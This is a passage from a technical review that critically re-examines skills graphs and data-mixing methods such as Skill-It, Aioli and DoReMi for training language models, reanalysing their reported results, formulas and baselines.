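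This comparison is weak support for that claim, though the claim may be right. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that guesses has a loss of about 0.69. In the curves that Chen and colleagues published, the loss stayed between roughly 0.68 and 0.72 for all 6,000 steps, whether the model trained on skill 4 alone or on skills 3 and 4. Neither model learned skill 4, so the result leaves open whether skill 3 would have helped with longer training.

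Skill 3 might also have failed to help because the model had not learned it yet. A skill presumably has to be at least partly learned before it can speed up learning another. In the mixture, the model received skill-3 data at half the usual rate, so it may not have learned skill 3 within 6,000 steps either. Skill 2 is easier, and the model may have learned it early enough to benefit from it. A fairer test would start from a model that had already mastered skill 3.

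The same curves are also the closest Chen and colleagues come to showing a strict prerequisite, since the model made no progress on skill 4 when trained on it alone but did when trained on skills 2 and 4 together. But failing to learn skill 4 in 6,000 steps doesn't show that the model can't learn it alone, because on other tasks models have improved suddenly after a long time without visible progress.

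### Earlier graphs of transfer between tasks

Researchers were already drawing graphs of which tasks help which others, and some controlled for things that the skills graphs do not. In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) mapped 26 computer vision tasks, such as estimating how far away each point in a photograph is (depth) or which way each surface faces (surface normals). They trained a separate network for each task, then froze the part that turns an image into an internal representation. For each pair of source and target tasks, they trained a small network to perform the target task using the source task's representation. The small network had 8 to 120 times less training data than the original ones, so it could succeed only if the useful information was easy to extract.

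They also used the same four million indoor images for all 26 tasks, so if depth is a better source than edge detection for some target, more suitable images cannot be the reason. LEGO and the addition task have much the same advantage, since their skills differ mainly in which letter or digit the question asks for. But in Natural Instructions, two task categories usually differ both in their texts and in what the model has to do with them, and either difference could produce an edge in the skills graph.

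Zamir and colleagues were surprised to find that transfer from surface normals to depth worked better than transfer from depth to normals, even though normals are easy to calculate from depth. As with the tens digit, the direction of mathematical derivation was a poor guide to what helps a neural network.

Much of what such a graph records may still be similarity between tasks. *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019) skips the transfer runs and directly compares the representations of the trained networks. These similarities are meaningfully related to the transfer that Zamir and Sax's group had measured. But similarity can't fully explain transfer, because the similarity between two tasks, such as predicting depth and predicting surface normals, is the same in both directions, while transfer can differ by direction.

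Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *TaskWeb*, did the same kind of work for language, with 22 tasks and about 25,000 training runs. They trained a model on the full dataset of a source task, then on 1,000 examples of a target task, and compared it with one trained only on those 1,000 examples. As one would expect, training on one set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations helped with another such set. More surprisingly, training on questions about social situations also helped with deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

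This design does not account for the amount of training on the source task, so a source that takes a hundred thousand examples to produce a small gain still counts as helpful. Chen and colleagues point this out and call their own edges stricter, because they fix the total amount of data across both skills. This is true of their definition and of the four mixtures, but not of the appendix, where they count only the target's data and so also leave the added data uncounted.

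The results of Kim and colleagues also depend on the model. The pattern of transfers was similar in small, medium and large versions of one model, but differed more between models of different designs.

### Must edges be one-way, acyclic and transitive?

Strict prerequisites must follow a consistent order, like topics in a syllabus. Two skills can't be strict prerequisites for each other, because a model could then never learn either. And if a model must learn A before B and B before C, it must learn A before C.

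Prerequisites in the weaker sense don't have to put skills in a strict order, and often they don't. Two skills can each make the other easier to learn, so the graph has an edge in both directions and neither skill comes first. Chen and colleagues exclude complete graphs, but this rules out only the case where every pair of skills is linked in both directions. Their definition still allows any number of smaller loops.

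Loops make it hard to turn a graph into a sequence of lessons. *SkillGraph* (2026), which concerns skills that AI agents collect and reuse rather than skills in training data, sorts skills into levels. A skill with no parents is at level 0, and any other skill is one level above its highest parent. If two skills are each other's parents, each would have to be above the other, which is impossible. *SkillGraph* therefore leaves out edges between skills that merely tend to occur together, since those edges run both ways, and its levels are tidy partly because of this exclusion.

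A graph can also look more orderly because of where its edges come from. In *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how language models learn material from successive developmental stages, the edges are a language model's guesses about what depends on what, with strengths from 1 to 5. Most edges run from earlier stages to later ones, and a small fraction run backwards. The guesses therefore mostly agree with the stages, but this isn't evidence that a model in training would benefit from that order, because the graph was built without any training runs.

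Measured transfer is much less regular. Kim and colleagues tested whether the sign of the transfer from A to B predicts the sign from B to A. The two signs agreed in only 97 of 210 pairs of tasks (46%), so one predicts the other about as well as a coin toss would. The researchers suggest that what a model learns from A may be useful for B without the reverse being true, as one would expect if some tasks build on others.

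But the same one-way edges can appear without any dependence between the skills. A task with a large and varied dataset may be a good source for almost any target, and a task that the model already does well has little room to improve as a target. To show that an edge's direction reflects the skills themselves, an experiment would at least have to give every source the same amount of data.

Kim and colleagues found something like transitivity. When the transfers from A to B and from B to C were both above a threshold, the transfer from A to C was usually positive too. Raising the threshold made this more likely, and in one example the share of positive transfers rose from 88% to 97%. This could mean that A helps C through B, or that A helps tasks in general and C is easy to improve, regardless of B. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often A helps tasks that B does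 not help.

Prerequisite relations may not be transitive. For example, practice with Spanish grammar could help a model write Spanish questions, and practice with Spanish questions could help it write English ones, even if Spanish grammar is no use for English questions. The skill that carries over to English is asking good questions, which Spanish grammar doesn't teach. Zamir and colleagues tested chains by transferring from a source task to an intermediate task and then to the target. In almost all cases, this did no better than transferring straight to the target. Their result comes from vision networks and may not hold for language models.

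Finally, some skills may help a target only in combination, which an edge from a single skill cannot represent. Zamir and colleagues found that two source tasks can hold complementary information about a target, so they allowed an edge to start from several tasks at once. They could not try every combination, since 26 tasks contain more than 50,000 sets of five, so they combined the five best individual sources for each target. This is sensible, but it would miss two skills that help only when combined. Both of Chen and colleagues' methods would also miss them, because neither trains on more than two skills at a time.

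## Choosing training data with a skills graph

A developer with a skills graph still has to decide how much of each data group to use. The simplest approach is to drop the groups with no edge to any skill she wants and draw equally from the rest. This balanced sampling keeps the shares fixed, so if the model masters single-digit sums in the first tenth of training, those sums keep their full share for the other nine tenths. Chen and colleagues designed Skill-It to avoid this waste. It measures the model's losses at intervals during training, then moves data towards the skills the model hasn't learned yet and the skills that help it learn those.

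### From a graph to a mixture

The developer divides training into rounds. For each round she chooses a share p_i for every data group i, and she wants the average loss over the skills she cares about to be as low as possible after the last round. She can't calculate the best sequence of mixtures, because she doesn't know how a given mixture will change the model. Chen and colleagues get around this by assuming a simple law. Let A_ij be the weight of the edge from group i to skill j, with A_jj for the effect of skill j's own data. One round of training then changes the loss on skill j from L_j to

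L_j · (1 − Σ A_ij p_i),

where the sum runs over the groups i. Suppose the loss on Spanish questions is 2.0, and the weights are 0.2 for Spanish questions themselves and 0.1 for English ones. A round of Spanish questions alone would cut the loss by 20%, to 1.6. A round split evenly between the two would cut it by 15%, to 1.7.

Under this law, how fast a group lowers the average loss depends on its score,

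s_i = Σ A_ij L_j,

where the sum now runs over the skills j. A group scores highly if it helps many skills, helps them a lot, or helps skills on which the loss is still high. If the developer simply minimised the predicted loss, she would spend the whole next round on the group with the top score, and the mixture might jump from one group to another every round. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use online mirror descent, a standard method for making a sequence of decisions, which adds a penalty for moving far from the current mixture. The new shares q_i are the ones that minimise

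−η Σ s_i q_i + Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

The second sum is the penalty, and the step size η determines how much the scores count against it. Because the shares must add up to 1, the minimum is where the derivative is the same for every share, which gives

q_i ∝ p_i · exp(η s_i).

The method multiplies each group's share by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the shares so they add up to 1.

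Over many rounds the exponents add up, so a group that was useful early keeps its advantage long after it has stopped being useful, and each new round changes the mixture less. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the scores from a moving window of recent rounds, usually the last three:

q_i ∝ exp(η · sum of s_i over the window).

The window changes the speed of adjustment, and it also means that the new mixture no longer starts from the previous one. If every loss falls to zero, every exponent becomes zero and the shares become equal, whereas the original rule would have left the mixture unchanged. In the first round, when there are no scores yet, the shares are proportional to exp(η Σ A_ij), which depends only on the total weight of the edges from each group.

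### A worked example

Take three skills, each with a weight of 1 on itself, and edges of 0.5 from skill 1 to skill 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3. Let the step size be 0.5 and the window one round. If all three losses are 0.7, skill 1 has a score of 0.7 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.4, skill 2 has 1.05 and skill 3 has 0.7. The exponentials of half these scores are 2.01, 1.69 and 1.42, so the shares are 39%, 33% and 28%. As the model learns the skills one after another, the shares change as follows:

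| Losses on skills 1, 2 and 3 | Share of skill 1 | Share of skill 2 | Share of skill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 0, 0.7, 0.7 | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| 0, 0, 0.7 | 31% | 31% | 37% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The largest share of the data moves up the chain, as intended. But skill 1 still gets 31% after the model has mastered it, because skill 1 has edges to skills that the model hasn't learned. This is a mistake, because if the loss on skill 1's examples is zero, their gradient is also zero, and training on them barely changes the model.

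### What the law leaves out

The mistake arises because the loss on skill 1 does not appear in the equations for skills 2 and 3. The law therefore describes transfer that starts with the first training step, and cannot represent the central idea of a prerequisite, that a model benefits from A once it has learned A. Suppose we train on equal shares of the three skills, starting from losses of 0.7. The law predicts losses of 0.47, 0.35 and 0.23 after one round, so the skill with two prerequisites improves fastest and the skill with none improves slowest. But on LEGO, the artificial task in which a model works out letters in a chain, the model learns skill 1 first.

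The law also conflicts with the main evidence for prerequisites. If the developer wants only one skill, the law predicts that the best mixture consists entirely of the group with the largest weight on that skill. In the LEGO graph, every skill has a weight of 1 on itself and its incoming edges have a weight of 0.5, so the predicted best mixture is the target skill alone. But Chen and colleagues had found that a model learns LEGO skill 3 faster from a mixture than from skill 3 alone. Skill-It mixes in other skills anyway, because the penalty keeps the shares from becoming too unequal.

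Finally, the rule accounts only for effects one round ahead. Suppose skill 1 helps skill 2 and skill 2 helps skill 3, but skill 1 has no direct edge to skill 3. If a developer wants only skill 3, the rule gives skill 1 a score of zero. Education researchers have traditionally cared about these indirect prerequisites.

Skill-It may still produce good data mixtures even if the law behind its rule is false, and experiments can test this directly.

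### Balance and the graph

Chen and colleagues tested Skill-It in three settings: learning every skill in the training data, learning one target skill, and learning skills that have no training data. They mostly used the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open language model, and averaged their results over five runs.

To teach the model every skill, the researchers trained it for 6,000 steps on LEGO and for 5,000 steps on 23 task categories from Natural Instructions. To test it on skills that had no training data, they trained it for 5,000 steps on 59 categories and measured the loss on 12 others. Balanced sampling here drew equally from every training category with an edge to at least one of the 12.

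| Experiment | Random sampling | Balanced sampling | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO, accuracy | 62.9% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Natural Instructions, 23 categories, mean loss | 2.173 | 2.115 | 2.103 |
| Natural Instructions, 12 unseen categories, mean loss | 2.546 | 2.572 | 2.540 |

On LEGO, the gain over random sampling was 36.5 points, and balanced sampling accounts for 35.6 of them. (In the conference version, Chen and colleagues revise the two accuracies to 62.1% and 99.3%, a gain of 37.2 points, though their abstract gives 37.5.) The random baseline drew from a dataset in which the five skills appeared in the proportions 1:1:1:3:5, so skills 1, 2 and 3 each got only 9% of the training. If the dataset had contained equal numbers of examples of each skill, random sampling would have been balanced sampling, and nearly all of the gain would have disappeared.

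Final accuracy understates what Skill-It adds, because balanced sampling leaves little room for improvement. Halfway through training, Skill-It was at least 9.9 points ahead of every other method (8.3 in the conference version), so it learned faster. Its final loss was also lower, at 0.012 compared with 0.046 for balanced sampling.

The random-sampling baseline devoted 45% of the training to skill 5, the hardest skill, compared with 20% under balanced sampling. Yet the model answered only 54% of skill-5 questions correctly after random sampling, barely better than guessing, and 98% after balanced sampling. The extra practice on skill 5 did not make up for less practice on the easier skills. This comparison does not use a skills graph, but it fits the idea that the easier skills are prerequisites.

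The Natural Instructions experiment separates the effect of the graph from that of balanced sampling more cleanly, because Chen and colleagues used a single round, so the mixture stayed fixed and did not depend on the losses. Without a graph, the single-round rule reduces to balanced sampling, so the graph's contribution is the gap between 2.115 and 2.103. That gap of 0.012 is about a sixth of the total gain of 0.070, and it is small compared with the variation between runs, which was around 0.03 for both methods. When Ge and colleagues later ran Skill-It on part of the same dataset, balanced sampling did better.

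In a single round, moreover, the rule uses only the total weight of the edges from each category, regardless of where they lead. Every edge that starts at question answering could point to a different category, and the mixture would be the same as long as the total weight didn't change. Even a large gain in this experiment would therefore have shown only that a developer should use more data from generally helpful categories, not that the model learns skills in a particular order.

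There may also be a simpler explanation for the gain, which is that Skill-It gives large categories more than an equal share of the training data but less than their natural share. As one would expect in that case, the loss with Skill-It lies between the losses with random and balanced sampling on 15 of the 23 categories. On question answering, for example, the loss was 2.277 with random sampling, 2.448 with Skill-It and 2.542 with balanced sampling. On stance detection the order was reversed, with losses of 1.810 for random sampling, 1.556 for Skill-It and 1.385 for balanced sampling. Chen and colleagues did not test a mixture halfway between the natural proportions and equal shares, which would be a good control because it needs no graph.

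On the 12 unseen categories, balanced sampling did worse than random sampling, probably because it gives a category with one very weak edge as much data as the most helpful category. The edge weights do help here. Skill-It had the lowest loss on 11 of the 12 categories, but its lead over random sampling on those 11 was only 0.001 to 0.016. The average lead of 0.006 means the model gave the correct next token about 0.6% more probability.

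### One target skill

For a single target, Chen and colleagues reused the four mixtures they had already compared with training on the target alone, and let Skill-It adjust the proportions in each mixture during training. Savings and reductions are relative to training on the target alone.

| Target skill | Measure | Equal shares | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO skill 3 | steps saved | 35.9% | 38.1% |
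| Ones digit | steps saved | 32% | 59% |
| Spanish questions | reduction in loss | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Stance detection | reduction in loss | 11% | 13.6% |

The 13.6% for stance detection appears in the abstract, but training on equal amounts of stance detection and text matching would give 11%. Adjusting the shares adds little on LEGO and the two Natural Instructions targets, but a lot on the ones digit. Chen and colleagues don't report results on that target without the graph or with fixed shares, so we can't tell which part of Skill-It was responsible.

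The researchers credit much of the gain from equal shares to the graph, because it identifies the prerequisites. But there was little to identify in these experiments, because they had already narrowed the choice to one other group for stance detection and three for Spanish questions. A better test would start with all 59 categories and one target, and check whether the graph picks out the few that help.

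### Removing the graph

To find out which parts of Skill-It matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one variant, they deleted every edge between different skills, so each skill's share of the training data depended only on its own loss. In another, they kept the graph but fixed the mixture at its starting value. They tested each variant with four step sizes.

The clearest support for the graph comes from LEGO with all five skills as targets. Skill-It reached a lower loss on every skill than the variant without edges or the variant with a fixed mixture. Without edges, the hard skills get a lot of data from the start, before the model has learned the easier ones. With a fixed mixture, the easier skills continue to get more data after the model has learned them. In Skill-It's mixture, skill 2 had the largest share at first, skill 1 fell below 10% within 1,000 steps, and skills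 3, 4 and 5 gained until about halfway through training. Since the first mixture depends only on the total weight of the edges from each skill, skill 2 must have had a higher total than skill 1, even though skill 1 is the start of the chain.

The other results are weaker. When LEGO skill 3 was the only target, Skill-It reached a loss of 0.05 in 2,000 steps, compared with 2,050 to 2,200 without edges. A fixed mixture did about as well. On Spanish questions and stance detection, Skill-It did better than both variants. On the 12 unseen categories, fixed mixtures reached average losses of 2.541 to 2.551 depending on the step size, and the best was within 0.001 of Skill-It.

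On three-digit addition, with all three digits as targets, neither removing the edges nor fixing the mixture made much difference to the average loss. Skill-It did better on the tens digit than the version without edges, and better on the ones digit than the version with a fixed mixture. Balancing the data didn't make much difference either. The random baseline already sampled the digits in nearly equal proportions (13:14:18), and its average loss was 0.011, compared with 0.012 for balanced sampling and 0.009 for Skill-It. This supports the explanation of the LEGO result, where the data was far from balanced and balancing it helped a lot.

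In the conference version, Chen and colleagues also tested how accurate the graph has to be. They added random noise to every edge weight, and Skill-It became worse than the baselines only when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with a weight of 0.5 for the LEGO edges. Replacing the graph from their pairwise method with one from the single-skill method, which takes less compute to build, changed the loss by no more than 0.011, and on LEGO the single-skill graph did slightly better.

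A developer can therefore use the method that takes less compute. But that method measures only transfer, so if Skill-It works equally well with either graph, its success is not evidence that the edges are prerequisites. A better test would be to reverse the direction of every edge, or shuffle the edges while keeping each skill's total weight, and see whether Skill-It performs worse.

### Paying for the graph

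Estimating the LEGO graph with the pairwise method originally took 15 runs of 6,000 steps, or 90,000 steps in total, to guide one training run of 6,000. Chen and colleagues found that much shorter runs give equally useful graphs. They used 1,500 steps per run instead of 6,000 on LEGO, and 50 instead of 600 for the unseen categories.

They then asked whether one would do better to skip the graph and spend the steps on more training. With these shorter runs, they compared Skill-It against random sampling with the extra steps:

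| Experiment | Steps, random | Loss, random | Steps, Skill-It | Loss, Skill-It |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO | 21,000 | 0.510 | 6,000 | 0.019 |
| Spanish questions | 1,800 | 2.430 | 600 | 2.338 |
| 12 unseen categories | 8,950 | 2.541 | 6,000 | 2.538 |

This is a useful control, but balanced sampling is a better comparison than random sampling for the first two experiments. Balanced sampling needs no graph once the developer has chosen the groups, and on LEGO it reached a loss of 0.046 in 6,000 steps. With 21,000 steps, it might well have beaten Skill-It. On Spanish questions, the reported percentages imply that balanced sampling reached a loss of about 2.36 in 600 steps, already lower than random sampling reached in 1,800. For the unseen categories, random sampling is the right comparison because it beat balanced sampling, and there Skill-It's lead shrinks to 0.003. Building the graph would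 be easier to justify if a developer could use it for many training runs.

### One billion tokens against three billion

The abstract also reports a larger-scale result using RedPajama, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources, including web pages, books, code and Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues took a model with 3 billion parameters that had already trained on a trillion tokens and trained it further on the seven sources, in fixed proportions chosen by Skill-It. After 1 billion tokens of this further training, its average accuracy on eight standard tests was higher than after 3 billion tokens with equal shares of every source.

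| Further training | Equal shares | Skill-It |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| 2 billion tokens | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 3 billion tokens | 64.3% | 64.4% |

The saving in tokens depends on the difference between 64.4% and 64.3% accuracy. Tripling the tokens raised accuracy by 0.1 points with equal shares and not at all with Skill-It. On a curve this flat, a tiny difference in accuracy corresponds to a large difference in tokens. The flatness is unsurprising, since 3 billion tokens is 0.3% of what the model had already been trained on.

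The individual tests don't show a consistent advantage either. After 3 billion tokens, Skill-It was ahead on three tests, behind on four and tied on one. Its largest lead was 1.5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, equal shares would have had the higher average. In the comparison from the abstract, Skill-It scored 82% on COPA, a test of cause and effect, against 81% for equal shares. COPA's usual evaluation set has 100 questions, so this is a difference of one question. That question raises Skill-It's average over the eight tests by 0.125 points, almost its entire lead of 0.14. Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results of this experiment varied between runs.

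The comparison also leaves out the training needed to estimate the graph. Chen and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens from each of the seven sources, and the total of 7 billion is more than twice the number used in the longer training run. The resulting mixture was 42% C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and 4% books. Because the step size was 100, the published formula would produce this tenfold ratio from a difference of only about 0.02 in the summed edge weights, so small errors in the graph could have changed the mixture a lot. Chen and colleagues don't report a run with RedPajama's own proportions, which would have been another natural baseline.

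### From a small model to a larger one

A developer could offset the compute needed to estimate a skills graph by estimating it on a small model and using it to train a much larger one. Chen and colleagues tested this by using graphs from the 125-million-parameter model to train a 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo. Skill-It had a lower average loss than random and balanced sampling on LEGO, and did better than equal shares on Spanish questions. It was the best method on 10 of the 12 unseen categories, compared with 11 for the small model.

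On the 23 Natural Instructions categories, the average loss was 1.985 with random sampling, 1.907 with balanced sampling and 1.883 with Skill-It. Skill-It's lead over balanced sampling is twice as large as it was for the small model, but this is weak evidence that the graph transfers well, because about 86% of the lead comes from one category, detecting punctuation errors. Balanced sampling did unusually badly there, with a loss of 3.188 against 2.726 for Skill-It, and random sampling beat both with 2.633. Over the other 22 categories, Skill-It led balanced sampling by only about 0.003 on average.

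The LEGO result is better evidence that something in the small model's graph carries over to the larger model. Skill-It again favored skill 2 early and the harder skills later, and the larger model performed better as a result, especially on skill 5. If the same graph is useful for both models, its dependencies are probably not specific to one set of parameters. They could still be specific to GPT-Neo, because both models share its design, and the transfers that Kim and colleagues measured varied more with a model's design than with its size. Estimating a graph on the larger model and running Skill-It with it would show how much performance a developer loses by using the small model's graph.

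## What later data-mixing research says about skills graphs

Skill-It measures its graph before the main training run and keeps the edge weights fixed throughout. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led the work on Skill-It, examined whether one measurement is enough and compared Skill-It with several other methods for choosing a data mixture. It found that the methods make nearly the same assumption about how a mixture affects the losses and differ mainly in the parameter values they use.

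### One equation, four matrices

Suppose the next round of training draws a share p_i from each data group i. Skill-It and two of the other methods implicitly assume that the loss on group j will change from L_j to

L_j − Σ A_ij p_i,

where the sum runs over the groups i, and A_ij is the effect that training on group i has on group j. (The full version has a scaling factor, which doesn't affect the best mixture.) The numbers A_ij form a matrix. Its diagonal entries are the effects of each group on itself, and the off-diagonal entries are the effects between groups, which play the part of edges in a skills graph.

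In Skill-It, A_ij is the current loss on group j times the fixed edge weight from i to j.

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) does not model effects between groups. It trains a reference model and then a second model, the proxy, and moves data towards the groups where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's. This is equivalent to using a matrix in which every off-diagonal entry is zero. Xie, Pham and colleagues used a 280-million-parameter proxy to choose the mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model, which reached their baseline's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Predictions improved on every group, including groups that received less data than before. Those groups presumably benefited from data in other groups, an effect that DoReMi's matrix cannot represent.

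In *DoGE* (2023), A_ij is the dot product of the gradients of groups i and j, recomputed during training. A_ij equals A_ji, apart from differences between the training and validation samples, so it can't show that definitions help with essays more than the reverse.

Data mixing laws, a method by Ye and colleagues, assume a curve instead of a straight line:

L_j = c_j + b_j · exp(−Σ A_ij p_i).

Here L_j is the loss at the end of a training run with a fixed mixture. The developer trains several models on different mixtures, fits the constants to the results, and chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

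### Results against balanced sampling

Chen, Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They scored each model by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 3.5 is a perplexity of about 33. The table shows how much each method's average perplexity differs from that of balanced sampling, and negative numbers are improvements. The last column is Aioli, the researchers' own method.

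| Sources | Skill-It | DoReMi | DoGE | Mixing laws | Aioli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, StackExchange | −0.326 | −0.307 | +0.419 | −0.241 | −0.205 |
| GitHub, C4 | +0.551 | +5.303 | +0.184 | −0.110 | −0.340 |
| Books, StackExchange | −0.728 | −0.217 | −0.678 | −0.644 | −0.439 |
| arXiv, Books, StackExchange | −0.568 | −0.393 | +1.843 | −0.599 | −0.226 |
| CommonCrawl, GitHub, Wikipedia | −0.195 | +6.898 | +0.604 | +0.242 | −0.196 |
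| All seven sources | −0.184 | +0.703 | +0.949 | +1.641 | −0.240 |

No earlier method beat balanced sampling in all six settings. The worst result, 6.9 points behind balanced sampling, came from DoReMi, the method that doesn't model effects between groups. Skill-It beat balanced sampling in five settings. Its average gain over all six was 0.242, close to Aioli's 0.274. Without the GitHub and C4 pair, Skill-It's average gain would have been well above Aioli's, at 0.400 compared with 0.261.

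Skill-It needs an extra training run for every group, while Aioli needs none. When the researchers limited the extra training to half the length of the main run, Skill-It beat balanced sampling in only three settings. A graph from shorter runs was therefore less reliable here than on LEGO.

On GitHub and C4, Skill-It gave GitHub an average of 58% of the data, whereas a direct search over fixed mixtures chose 30%. To find out why methods make such mistakes, Chen, Hu and colleagues saved models partway through training, trained copies for 100 more steps on many mixtures, and fitted the matrix that best explained the changes in loss. The linear equation fit these changes well, with an average R² of 0.947 (1 would be perfect). The methods' own matrices were often far from the fitted ones, and their closeness to the fitted matrices accounted for about half the variation in the methods' performance.

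The researchers plot the closeness score for each method but don't give a number for Skill-It. The score is also a poor test of a skills graph because it compares only each group's total effect on all groups, so a matrix could score perfectly even with every edge in the wrong place.

### When the effects change during training

If the effect of one group on another changes as the model learns, a graph from before training becomes outdated. Skill-It partly adjusts for this by multiplying each edge weight by the current loss. But the relative usefulness of two groups for the same skill stays fixed, even after the model has mastered one of those groups.

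The fitted matrices did change. These are the effects for GitHub and C4 in a run that began with equal shares:

| Training on | Loss measured on | After 2,000 steps | After 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | GitHub | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| GitHub | C4 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| C4 | GitHub | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| C4 | C4 | 0.087 | 0.015 |

After 2,000 steps, training on GitHub slightly raised the loss on C4, but by 4,000 steps it no longer did. Chen, Hu and colleagues emphasize that the more useful group also changed, from GitHub (a total effect of 0.135 against 0.098) to C4 (0.017 against 0.016). The second difference is tiny, though, and the order never changed for arXiv and StackExchange, so the matrices are only weak evidence that the best group to train on changes. They are good evidence that effects shrink during training.

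*AutoMixer* (2025) also measures effects repeatedly, estimating the influence of training examples at several points in training. It does this because it is hard to tell which data helps a model learn a skill until the model has begun to show that skill, which the paper calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The single-skill method for building a graph has the same problem.

Aioli re-estimates the matrix in each of 20 rounds. With two groups, it spends part of the round alternating between a mixture of 62.5% GitHub and 37.5% C4 and the reverse. Suppose the loss on C4 falls by 0.04 under the first mixture and by 0.06 under the reverse. If x is the effect of GitHub on C4 and y is the effect of C4 on itself, then

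0.625x + 0.375y = 0.04 and 0.375x + 0.625y = 0.06,

which gives x = 0.01 and y = 0.09. Aioli then uses the estimates to choose the mixture for the rest of the round. The calculation magnifies noise, because x − y is four times the difference between the two measured falls.

### Did the gains need effects between groups?

Aioli's average gain of 0.274 is less than 1% of the perplexity. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested two simpler versions to see where the gain came from. Without the effects between groups (the matrix's off-diagonal entries), the average gain was 0.230, or 84% of the original. With the matrix estimated only once, at the start, it was 0.163 (the average of the six published results, although the table prints 0.140). On average, updating the matrix mattered more than including effects between groups.

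The individual settings only partly fit this pattern. On GitHub and C4, the researchers' example of change over time, estimating the matrix once gave a gain of 0.333, almost the same as the full method's 0.340. Removing the effects between groups cut the gain to 0.178. With all seven sources, the single estimate did best of the three versions. These differences are small compared with the effect of tuning. On arXiv and StackExchange, Aioli's gain ranged from 0.003 to 0.283 depending on how much of each round was spent estimating the matrix.

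Ge and colleagues tested data-mixing methods on data closer to skills. On the original 38 task categories from Natural Instructions, where Skill-It had done worse than balanced sampling, Aioli also did worse, by 0.031. Ge and colleagues' own method beat balanced sampling by 0.071, the largest gain on this dataset. It re-estimates effects between groups from gradients, but these effects are the same in both directions, so its matrix cannot represent which of two skills comes first. On a collection of worked solutions to hard maths problems, which they had regrouped by meaning, their method did no better than balanced sampling.

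### Why data sources are a poor test of prerequisites

A defender of skills graphs can reply that the *Aioli* experiments barely test them, because the data is grouped by source rather than by skill. There is little reason to expect GitHub text to be a prerequisite for Wikipedia text, or the reverse. Each source contains many skills, so averaging over them could hide a dependency between two skills. The sources also overlap, since C4 consists of filtered CommonCrawl pages.

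Average perplexity is a questionable measure too, for the same reason as validation loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues also gave their seven-source models eight standard tests, and lower perplexity went with slightly lower accuracy. Data mixing laws produced the worst perplexity but the best average accuracy, 33.3% against 30.5% for balanced sampling. Nearly all of that lead came from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where a weak model can score higher by giving the more common answer more often. So the tests don't show that the model learned more skills with the mixing laws.

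The linear equation is also less accurate for tasks than for sources. On nine tasks from Natural Instructions, its average R² was 0.419. It fitted multiple-choice and yes-or-no tasks particularly badly, perhaps because the model stopped improving on them early.

Like Skill-It's law, neither the linear equation nor data mixing laws can represent a skill that the model learns best from a mixture. In the published matrices for two pairs of sources, each group's own data was more than four times as effective as the other group's, so no effect between groups would count as an edge.

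One pair, Books and C4, behaved more like LEGO. The loss on Books was lowest when the training data included some C4, and both laws fitted this pair poorly. Chen, Hu and colleagues reasonably treat it as a minor exception because it hardly changed the mixture with the lowest average loss, but it is the most interesting pair in the study for someone looking for prerequisites.

### Effects between finer topics and tasks

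Effects between groups matter most when the developer has no training data for her target, because she must then rely on data from other groups. In one such experiment, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained on arXiv, Books and GitHub and tested on StackExchange. Compared with balanced sampling, Skill-It lowered perplexity by 5.8 points, DoGE by 7.6 and Aioli by 4.0. These gains are far larger than in the main experiments, but balanced sampling is a weak baseline here because it gives unhelpful sources as much weight as helpful ones.

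Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, ran a similar test with tasks instead of sources. They generated eight kinds of exercise from the same collection of neuroscience papers, so that the exercises differed mainly in the task. They then fine-tuned models on sets of 6,000 examples, split equally among some of the kinds, and tested them on a kind they had left out.

Some effects had opposite signs in the two directions. For a model with 32 billion parameters, replacing an average exercise with definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts, by 5.3 points. Replacing an average exercise with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. We would expect this asymmetry if knowing the terms were a prerequisite for reasoning with them. Similarity can't explain the asymmetry, and choosing exercises by similarity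 to the target gave accuracies 3 to 10 points lower on multi-hop questions and critiques of research methods.

The effects were useful for choosing data. Training on all seven other exercises raised accuracy on multi-hop questions only from 20% to 22%, while the mixture that Siboni and Rostami selected from their measurements reached 34%. But most of the gain came from leaving out the critiques, which interfered with multi-hop questions, and avoiding a harmful exercise doesn't identify a prerequisite. The scores also come from automatically comparing the answers with model-written ones, so some effects may reflect style. When the researchers compared only single-sentence answers, two of the eight gains and losses they tested vanished or reversed.

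Web data gives more reason to suspect similarity rather than prerequisites. *Olmix* (2026) examines how a developer can add a collection of code to an existing mixture while recomputing as few of the old proportions as possible. Among the web topics, software development was by far the one whose proportion was most worth recomputing. Code and web pages about software overlap so much that similarity could explain this result without any dependency between skills.

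"Prerequisite" suggests more than a one-way effect. If A prepares a model for B, then A's data should make B's data more useful, so the benefit of using both should exceed the sum of their separate benefits. A linear matrix has no term for this. *LinMix* (2026) divides web data into as many as 288 combinations of topic and format, but still assigns each one a single effect and adds the effects together. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that such sums predicted the results of 254 mixtures well, though all were variations on one recipe. Using separate effects alone, Siboni and Rostami could predict 77% of the variation in unseen mixtures on one model and 75% on another. Adding terms for pairs of exercises raised these shares to 84% and 85%.

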